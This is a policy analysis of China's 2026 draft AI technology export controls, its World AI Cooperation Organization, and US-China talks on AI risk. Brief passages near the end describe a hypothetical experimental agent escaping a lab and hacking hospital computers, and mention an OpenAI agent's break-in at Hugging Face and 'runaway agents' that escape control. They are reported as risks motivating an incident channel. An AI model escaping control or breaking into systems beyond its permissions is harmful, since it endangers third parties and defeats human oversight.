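One part of the policy took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any listed technology. They must register when they transfer ownership to a foreigner, when they license the technology for use abroad, and when the owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

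The rule on changes of control would cover a future company like Manus if its technology met the list's criteria. It would probably apply when the company moved its technology to Singapore, before any American buyer appeared. Open-weight developers face more uncertainty. An open licence also lets foreigners use Chinese technology, so a cautious company would register before publishing a model that meets the criteria.

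The list was still a draft in late October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The ministries took public comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

### Why Beijing wants the controls

MOFCOM's first reason is that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to attack critical systems. This is convincing for malicious code and vulnerability tools, but much less so for large models. A company can withdraw a dangerous hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights, so a government mainly afraid of misuse would put the strictest controls on open releases. MOFCOM proposes some of the lightest controls for them. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* had raised the question in the summer of whether the talk of controls reflected real fear about AI or worry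 that know-how was leaking abroad.

For large models, the draft fits the second explanation better. Its restrictions fall mostly on private transfers of unpublished technology and on sales of control, much as the Manus decision did. Publishing weights gives foreign rivals the finished model, but it also attracts users to Chinese companies and leaves the engineers and their unpublished methods in China.

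It is harder to show that China meant the restrictions as a bargaining tool. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told China Money Network that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and might provoke new American restrictions. But the talks with companies began before Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and MOFCOM published the draft three days before Washington announced its order on DeepSeek, so the draft was not retaliation for either. It would also give China little leverage in AI, because American officials were trying to keep Chinese models out of the United States. American factories, by contrast, could not easily do without Chinese rare earths.

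American law clearly influenced the design. MOFCOM says it consulted international practice, and the figure of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, which the Trump administration rescinded, would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more computing than that, but not published weights. Beijing is now proposing something similar through a catalogue it already had. The decision to introduce controls owes less to the American example than to Manus and to Chinese companies now having models worth protecting.

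### Beijing's case against technology barriers

Since 2022, Chinese ministries have accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and interfering with normal trade. MOFCOM now justifies controls on solar technology by citing the technology's growing use in space, defence and uncrewed equipment. It rejects the same kind of argument, that civilian goods have military uses, when Americans make it about chips.

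MOFCOM answers that the revision is routine, covers few technologies and targets no country. The claim that it is routine is weak, because this revision would add 40 entries, while the July 2025 revision added one, changed one and removed three. MOFCOM's argument about scope is stronger. It says most AI technology will remain free to export, and the controls do not apply to products made with the listed technologies, so they are much narrower than its suspended rare earth rules. Analysts quoted by the Global Times add that China once mainly imported technology and now exports it too, so it needs the sort of protection that other exporters have. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) likewise presents protecting core technology as compatible with openness.

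American officials have said openly that they want to hold back China's chip industry, and their rules name China. The Chinese draft names no adversary and would let foreigners keep using nearly every Chinese model, but it would not treat all countries alike. MOFCOM promises easier terms for members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding signatories include no major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

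In a speech in Shanghai that July, Xi had put open source and sharing first and safety second, and promised more laws to keep AI under control. Chinese laboratory leaders told the Asia Society that summer that they had felt no official pressure to close their models. This lack of pressure was easy to reconcile with the draft while Chinese companies were catching up and needed users. If a Chinese company built the world's best model, MOFCOM would have a stronger reason to refuse the licence it now promises to issue automatically.

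## China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization

MOFCOM's draft export rules promise easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China designed. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The White House had published its AI Action Plan three days earlier. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and the conference released China's Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day.

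Li was speaking at an annual conference with a fixed date, and the idea was almost two years old. Chinese officials also could not have designed an international organization in three days.

### From the 2023 initiative to a treaty

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after BIS tightened its chip controls. The text that China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission gives development and security equal weight and asks countries to build consensus through dialogue. It also opposes "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which very likely refers to the US chip controls that had begun a year before the announcement. The initiative supports talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI.

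Beijing next took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which on 1 July 2024 adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States. In March of that year, China had sponsored an American resolution on safe AI for development. Neither resolution is binding. The Chinese one calls for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, and China later put almost the same words into WAICO's founding agreement.

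Xi first promoted the organization himself on 1 November 2025, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea that it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters (2025). Trump had left the country two days earlier, after the Busan meeting. TechInformed reports that the leaders endorsed their own APEC programme to build AI skills in the region.

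### The two plans of July 2025

The American and Chinese action plans cover many of the same subjects.

| Subject | American plan, 23 July | Chinese plan, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A federal centre tests leading models for national security risks, and agencies fund research on controlling AI | Countries assess risks, share information about threats and look for common safety rules |
| Open source | American companies publish models that the world then builds on | Countries build shared open-source communities and exchange "non-sensitive" technology |
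| Developing countries | No separate programme, but any country that joins the American alliance can buy | Help with data centres, networks, training and joint laboratories |
| The UN | American diplomats resist burdensome rules and Chinese influence | The UN is the main channel for governing AI |
| Technology exports | Full packages for partners, no advanced chips for adversaries | No export rules, and a general call for open cooperation |

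The Chinese and American governments are closest on open source, which both treat as a way to spread technology, and furthest apart on the UN. The Americans are more concrete on safety because the White House gave tasks to named agencies, so anyone can check whether those agencies carried them out. The Chinese plan addresses all countries and sets no amounts or deadlines, so it is nearly impossible for any country to violate it.

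The word "non-sensitive" left Beijing free to decide later which technology to keep, and MOFCOM made a first list 15 months afterwards.

### What the organization can do

The founding agreement is a treaty that China has signed and its legislature has ratified, so it binds China more firmly than the 2025 plan. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analyzed it article by article (2026). WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its purposes are to make AI available to everyone, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address AI's risks. Its tasks are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, support training, align technical standards and national rules, encourage open-source work, and contribute to UN discussions.

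The organization's headquarters are in Shanghai. A Council of all the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and members can leave with a year's notice.

Each member has one vote, and China has no veto. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 have to attend, and 18 votes would then be enough. (Magliveras gives the minimum for the original 29 signatories as 13, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 rounds up to 14.) China, the host, could therefore lose a vote, but 18 governments would have to be willing to vote against it.

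Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the poorest. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and WAICO can earn revenue from its projects. For example, a Chinese cloud company could pay for a training centre in Africa if the Council agreed that the gift would not distort the organization's aims. Companies get no vote, although a CGTN (2025) commentary praised the organization's "corporate voting rights" a year before the signing. Magliveras's account of the agreement mentions no such rights.

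The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras worries that an organization of three would be little more than a bilateral arrangement, since two members would make a quorum. He says one vote could then carry a decision, although the other member present would have to abstain.

### Who joined

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that no country had publicly said it would join before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed at the ceremony. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records a second ceremony on 31 July for countries including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (SESEC, 2026) lists 37 members in early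 August.

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Brunei, Pakistan, Iran, Oman |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
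| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's population. By standard population figures, the share is about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

The list contains several American adversaries, but it also includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, which are not Chinese clients. India's World notes that strongly Western-aligned countries stayed away. So did India and the United Arab Emirates, which has some of the largest AI ambitions of any developing country. Both belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that some analysts think is behind WAICO, and both joined Pax Silica, the American minerals and chip scheme, in early 2026.

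Some WAICO members had already joined Western-led bodies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD and is described by SESEC as WAICO's counterpart. Kenya helped found the network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024. Joining WAICO required little of these governments, and they did not have to give up their existing arrangements with the United States. Yan Xuetong had predicted this kind of hedging.

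### What other governments say

Foreign leaders' praise reaches readers mostly through Chinese state media, which choose what to quote. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, appreciates China's leadership and thinks WAICO could become a leading institution. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI and every nation needs a say. This resembles Li's argument from the year before, but it isn't specific to WAICO, and it applies to Chinese companies as much as to American ones.

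BRICS Africa Channel reports that South Africa sent its science minister, Blade Nzimande, to sign. Togo sent its minister for digital transformation, while Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed through their embassies in Beijing. Sending a minister suggests more interest in the organization's work, though it is a rough guide.

Most governments probably gave the agreement little public scrutiny. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, noted in its survey of the members that the founding text was not yet available, so outsiders knew little about the organization's structure or budget.

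Ratification will show how committed the members are. China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, as Xinhua reported. He also said that China would work to get the organization running. An Economic Daily commentary reposted on Sina contrasted China's ratification in less than four months with slow and fragmented AI governance elsewhere. No other member appears to have announced a ratification by early December, so the agreement still needed two more to take effect.

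China hosted the APEC meetings in Shenzhen later that November, but APEC was a poor place to win support for WAICO because it works by consensus, the United States is a member, and only six of its 21 members were on the August list. APEC's AI work that year was also more practical. According to its *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026), participants in a July forum in Chengdu thought the next challenge was to turn AI into benefits for businesses and communities. China's internet regulator opened the forum by calling for closer cooperation on AI that was open, safe and centred on people. That call matched WAICO's programme almost word for word, so countries could already discuss the programme without a new organization.

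### A public good, a market or a rival bloc

One reason to take China's offer at face value is that many developing countries lack the computing power and trained people to use AI, and have had little influence on the rules governing it. American policy offers these countries products if they join an alliance, while China does not ask them to join one. Chinese companies also already give away models that poor countries can run and adapt.

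Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see a commercial purpose in the proposal. They argue that as Chinese standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will face higher costs and more political dilemmas. For example, if a member country adopted safety tests modelled on China's, a Chinese developer would already have passed similar tests at home, while an American developer would have to prepare new documents and perhaps decide whether to accept limits on political content. WAICO's matching service could help Chinese companies more directly by introducing them to ministries that need software.

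This mechanism is plausible but still a prediction. WAICO has issued no standards, and its members can buy from anyone. A clinic that gets a working system cheaply is also better off, even if the supplier wanted profit or market share.

Others are more concerned with political norms. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that Beijing's AI diplomacy used to concentrate on infrastructure and technical standards and now aims to reshape global norms and institutions. One norm Beijing promotes is respect for national sovereignty, which SESEC traces to the 2023 initiative. In practice, it means that a government may decide what AI can say to its citizens without foreign objections, which suits several of the founding members.

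CEIAS, a Central European think tank, published several experts' views of WAICO. One regards Serbia's membership as a wake-up call because a European state is lending legitimacy to an alternative to AI rules based on human rights, but finds China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective. Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the European Union, and if they joined, they would have to apply the EU's AI Act whatever WAICO recommends. Another contributor, Veronika Blablová, suggests that it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms. Much of the agreement is about training, matching and technology, which lends her view some support.

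Some Chinese writing presents the organization as a challenge to Washington. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese open-source research institute that contrasts a multilateral, open Chinese path for the world with an American path of export controls and exclusive blocs. But the institute is not an authoritative source. Xi himself described WAICO as an answer to the Global South, and any state may apply, including the United States. In May 2026, two months before the signing, he had also agreed with Trump to start AI talks between their governments, which suggests that isolating Washington was not his main aim.

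The Trump administration has itself done much to isolate the United States. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue, and in February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Less than two years earlier, the United States and China had sponsored each other's AI resolutions. China's position on the UN changed little in that time, while a large shift in the American position made China the more welcome partner for governments that wanted international rules.

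The American chip controls gave Beijing a grievance, which Chinese diplomats turned into a general principle against discrimination, and the American retreat from the UN made China's proposal more attractive to other countries. China would want influence over AI rules even without these American policies, because it has a large AI industry of its own.

### What China has supplied

Open models are the strongest part of China's offer, but their availability depends little on WAICO. Chinese companies were publishing them for their own commercial reasons well before WAICO existed, and a developer in Nairobi can download one without membership. MOFCOM's draft controls would add a licensing step for the largest new models.

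Training is a more modest contribution. At the July 2026 conference Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*. If all the places went to the other 37 WAICO members, each would get about 27 a year, but developing countries outside WAICO are also eligible. Training 27 officials could help a small ministry, but it is close to nothing for Indonesia or Brazil. China also proposed cooperation centres with BRICS, the African Union and the regional groups of South-East Asia and Latin America.

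Many of these countries lack compute more than anything else, and it is the resource China is least able to provide. Chinese companies are themselves short of advanced chips, and neither Xinhua's account of the founding nor SESEC's mentions an amount of computing power for other members. Huawei could sell its AI chips abroad, but buyers also have to consider how the American government might react. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American export rules. Within days a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on them, and then withdrew the remarks.

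The remote-access rule of November 2026 may strengthen China's case for WAICO. Three of the five countries it singles out (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) are founding members, though BIS did not mention the organization. Governments that have just lost easy access to Nvidia's chips may be more receptive to China's promise of non-discrimination, even though China has few chips to spare.

### Whether China binds itself

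Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would find it hard to ignore them. But the functions he lists are much less demanding, with members aligning, coordinating, sharing and promoting. Their clearest obligation is to pay dues, and his account describes no inspections and no penalty for a member that releases a dangerous model.

Some lawyers had hoped for a stronger organization than the one China proposed. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law site, used China's proposal as the starting point for a body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Such a body could, for example, examine a Chinese company's most capable model before the company published it. China has not offered such inspections, and it would be hard to persuade Beijing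 to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors while American companies stayed outside the organization. The proposal is also limited to civilian AI, which keeps the PLA's systems out of the discussion.

WAICO members are supposed to create a non-discriminatory environment for AI, yet in trade, the draft from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) favours countries that join, much as the White House favours countries that align with American controls. The Chinese terms are looser, because members can still buy American chips and need not punish anyone. But MOFCOM can withdraw the privilege at any time. A treaty commitment not to restrict exports to other members would have required China to give something up, as would a fixed share of computing power for the poorest members. WAICO's Council could still ask for either once it meets, and China would then have to vote on the request in front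 of the countries it invited.

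## Whether chip controls made Beijing more willing to discuss AI risk

While China was setting up WAICO without the United States, it was talking to Washington about the dangers of AI. Officials from the two governments first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second meeting until September 2026. The chip controls stayed in force throughout. Some American officials think such pressure makes Beijing more willing to talk, while many Chinese scholars think it makes Beijing less willing because it destroys the trust needed for talks.

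| Date | Talks on AI risk | American measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | – | First broad chip controls |
| October–November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI (15 November) | Second round of chip controls (17 October) |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | – |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear weapons | – |
| December 2024–January 2025 | – | Third round of chip controls, then the AI Diffusion Rule |
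| April–July 2025 | – | Washington restricts the H20, then allows it again |
| January 2026 | – | Washington agrees to consider H200 sales |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue | – |
| July–early September 2026 | – | Threat of sanctions on Chinese model makers, then the distillation advisory |
| 20 September 2026 | First session of the dialogue, in New York | – |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Agreement on an incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington | – |
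| 16 November 2026 | – | Remote-access rule |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | – |

Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks four weeks after BIS tightened its chip controls, so the tightening did not prevent an agreement. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks four months after Washington loosened the rules for the H200, so Beijing did not need new chip restrictions to return to talks.

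### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official US-China meeting on AI risk, held in Geneva, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that its delegation had objected firmly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, so Beijing did raise the controls at the meeting.

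Two months later, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, which shows that it was willing to break off a security dialogue over a separate grievance. But it had taken no similar step over the chip controls, which had been in place for almost two years.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, so they only had to negotiate when and where to say so. Governments that distrust each other can make such a statement because neither gives anything up, but it provides no way to check what either does.

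BIS issued its third round of chip controls 16 days after the statement, and Biden left office seven weeks later. The two governments announced no AI talks in 2025. The new controls may have contributed to this, but the Trump administration was also less interested in AI risk. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as the Manila Times reports in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

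### How the talks resumed

MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials had to assume that Americans could now find flaws in software that China also uses, and that Chinese defenders could not use the same tool to fix them.

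Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. China announced an AI dialogue as an outcome of the summit, but about a week later the United States had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls had not been discussed, although Nvidia's chief executive had joined Trump's delegation at the last minute.

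The first session took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan, as part of a round of trade talks. The trade truce, then due to expire on 10 November, was at the top of the agenda, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) adds that Bessent wanted an emergency hotline and a common understanding of major dangers such as runaway agents.

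MOFCOM called the session the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism. 每经网 reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two delegations. Both had much more power than the diplomats and advisers in Geneva, but neither is a specialist in AI. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned in July that senior officials would be useful only if they brought technical experts, and MOFCOM did not mention any.

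Xi began his state visit three days later. The two countries agreed to establish the AI dialogue formally, hold the next round in November and open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

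### What the incident channel can do

Suppose an experimental agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and started breaking into hospital computers in the United States. Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that the attack was an accident and explain how to stop the agent. American officials would lose less time working out whether China had attacked deliberately. But a warning would reveal that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of its software, so Beijing would have a reason to wait until it was sure what had happened.

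The governments have not said publicly how they would handle such a case. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that their statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. As Xi's visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The White House confirmed the channel after they published, but their description remains fair because neither government has announced a duty to report.

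The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 suggests firmer rules. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to deal with specific problems in November. It suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do about a government that fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have a say.

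Bessent's plans for November were less demanding. He expected the two governments to share methods for testing models and to establish the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If the state-media account reflects Beijing's position, the Chinese negotiators wanted stricter rules for the channel than the Americans, who had proposed it.

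### Whether the November round took place

Bessent described these plans at a dinner in New York on 10 November and said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation in science and technology. But all the remarks about AI risk in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) come from Bessent.

BIS released the remote-access rule six days later, and MOFCOM threatened countermeasures the day after that. Xi nonetheless told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's report on the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), adds that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" and that the two countries would draw up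 an action plan for their relationship. It does not mention chips or a round of the AI dialogue.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reports only Xi's general remark about human control and no agreement on military AI, so Bessent's account needs confirmation from Beijing.

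Trump also told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That leaves bilateral talks as almost the only official setting where Beijing can raise AI risk with this administration.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate round planned for November. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had been held, postponed or cancelled. Officials may have met without publicity, or the presidents' conversation may have replaced the round. The only known results are the presidents' remarks and Bessent's account of them.

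Abiri thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would have been a start.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The controls gave Washington leverage | Beijing avoids talks until the controls hurt, then offers to discuss AI risk in return for relief |
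| The controls destroyed trust | Beijing delays or cancels talks when Washington tightens the controls, and returns when it relaxes them |
| China depends less on American chips | Beijing stops raising the controls in AI talks and reacts more calmly to new ones |
| The talks had other causes | Talks follow scares about AI-enabled hacking and the trade calendar, whatever happens to the controls |

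More than one of these could be true, and some of the evidence fits several of them.

### Leverage

Bessent has said that China is willing to talk because the United States leads in AI. The chip controls are only one cause of that lead. Mythos gives his claim some support, because an American company had a capability that Chinese companies lacked, and a Chinese institution asked for access and did not get it. If the controls helped keep Chinese companies behind, as DeepSeek's founder and Kyle Chan suggest, they contributed indirectly to Beijing's interest in talking.

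There is much less evidence that Washington used the controls as leverage. Greer said that nobody discussed them in May, and the September talks left them out. His statement is not conclusive, because a trade negotiator facing a suspicious Congress has good reason to deny bargaining over chips. A threat can also influence talks without anyone mentioning it. Beijing's behaviour is better evidence. Bessent complained in November of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, so Washington could hardly have used access to that chip to win concessions.

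Beijing also did not seem to need persuading to discuss AI risk. Xi proposed global cooperation on it in October 2023, China was the first to announce the dialogue in May 2026, and its commerce ministry asked for talks on AI in July, September and October. American officials proposed the alert system, but the US president was reluctant to go further.

The pressure may still have given Beijing a different reason to value the dialogue, since MOFCOM made those requests while protesting American charges and sanctions. A dialogue led by the two countries' chief trade negotiators would be a convenient place to raise them. American pressure could therefore have made Beijing more willing to hold AI talks without making it more interested in AI risk.

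### Distrust

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that Western governments usually think they can build trust gradually through rules and transparency, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. When distrust is deep, Xiao says, Chinese officials often judge that formal cooperation on a sensitive technology would carry more risk than benefit. Many in China also believe that American talk of security hides an intention to contain their country. On this view, every new chip control makes the next round of talks harder to arrange.

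This fits the Geneva meeting well, since the Chinese delegation used it partly to protest and no second meeting followed for 28 months. But it fits badly with what happened in 2026. Washington threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions in July and accused six of them of industrial-scale copying on 8 September, yet He Lifeng met Bessent to discuss AI 12 days later. Xi also called for more communication on AI risk that same week, despite the remote-access rule.

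If Beijing called off the November round because of the rule, the case for distrust would look much stronger. China announced a suspension of nuclear talks in 2024, but so far it has not announced one here. *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, a CNA analysis (2026), reports that analysts see the new chip curbs as one of several threats to the calmer relationship, along with the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington.

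Xiao offers a way to reconcile the theory with these events. Because AI risks cross borders, Xiao thinks the two countries could cooperate on narrow technical matters without trusting each other. Xiao's suggestions include exchanging information about system failures and accidents, and keeping communication lines open in a crisis. Less than seven months after the essay appeared, the two governments agreed to an incident channel. Trust is evidently not strictly necessary for an arrangement that requires little sacrifice or commitment from either government.

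Distrust probably limits what Washington and Beijing are prepared to discuss. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants one goal of the talks to be agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. A Chinese official who already suspects Washington of trying to contain China would see such an agreement as another form of chip control. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against any such bargain, and warn Washington not to use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do or to push China away from open models.

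They prefer what Matt Sheehan calls "parallel" action. Each government would explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would adopt useful ideas without asking for anything in return. For example, a Chinese agency might learn of an American method for testing whether a model can write malicious code and start using it on Chinese models. This approach needs little trust because neither side depends on the other keeping a promise, but it gives neither much reason to accept a safeguard that would slow its own companies.

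### Talks between experts

Scholars and former officials kept meeting when their governments did not. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao works, have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts take part without formally representing their governments. The participants have produced a joint glossary of AI terms, which is useful because one Chinese word covers both "safety" and "security".

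Official plans now resemble some of these experts' ideas. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen meeting, for example, goes further than Sun Chenghao's proposal to extend human control to other strategic weapons. No public evidence shows that the presidents took the idea from the scholars. Experts also help with the details of talks governments have already agreed to hold. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion on how to run the new dialogue.

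The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue began three years before the first broad chip controls and continued after them. Chinese experts, at least, were therefore interested in discussing AI risk before the controls. The dialogue is weaker evidence of the leadership's interest, since scholars can explore an idea without committing their government to it. A government that distrusts another may even prefer to test ideas through scholars first.

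### Falling dependence on American chips

In Geneva in 2024, Beijing complained about American restrictions, but the 2026 talks on AI risk did not cover chips. In between, Chinese chipmakers improved and Beijing started to limit purchases of Nvidia chips. This suggests that American chips mattered less to China, so it could discuss AI risk without first settling the dispute over them.

China still depended heavily on American chips in late 2026, many of them rented abroad. Bessent said China was trying to build its own chip technology but was "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but few independent estimates of Chinese chip production contradict him.

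Beijing also kept raising the subject of chips. They were still in dispute in Shenzhen, as Ng reports, and were absent only from the discussion of AI risk. American officials may have kept them out of that discussion, since Washington had its own reasons not to negotiate over them. McGuire, who wants stricter controls, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who want modest technical talks, all say the dialogue should not cover chips.

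Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia purchases are a better explanation than falling dependence. The Chinese government was itself keeping most of the available H200s out of the mainland, so it would have gained little by asking for more of them in talks about AI risk. That could change if the remote-access rule leaves Chinese companies short of computing power.

### Hacking and the trade truce

Alarm about AI-enabled hacking explains the timing in 2026 better than the chip controls do. Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue 37 days after Anthropic's announcement, and Bessent said its purpose was to keep such models away from nonstate actors. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July gave officials a recent example of a serious incident when they discussed the alert system in September. Both the American proposal for the channel and the Chinese state-media account of it mention AI systems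 that escape control.

The trade truce gave the governments a forum for discussing AI. The same officials handled AI, tariffs and rare earths, and MOFCOM reported on the AI session in the same briefing as tariff cuts and the truce extension. The presidents were due to meet four times in 2026 and needed results to announce. An AI channel was a result they could announce without changing tariffs or export controls.

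The truce alone was not enough, since it began in October 2025, more than six months before the presidents agreed to discuss AI. Hacking cannot explain the earlier talks, which Biden and Xi agreed to in 2023, more than two years before Mythos. At that time, the two governments were trying to repair relations after a bad year, and ChatGPT had made AI important enough for presidents to discuss. Both times, a calmer relationship coincided with a new worry about AI shortly before the governments agreed to talk.

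This explanation is the best supported of the four, though American pressure may still have contributed indirectly. The new channel for AI talks came partly from the dispute that the truce ended, but that dispute was mostly about measures other than the chip controls.

### What would settle the question

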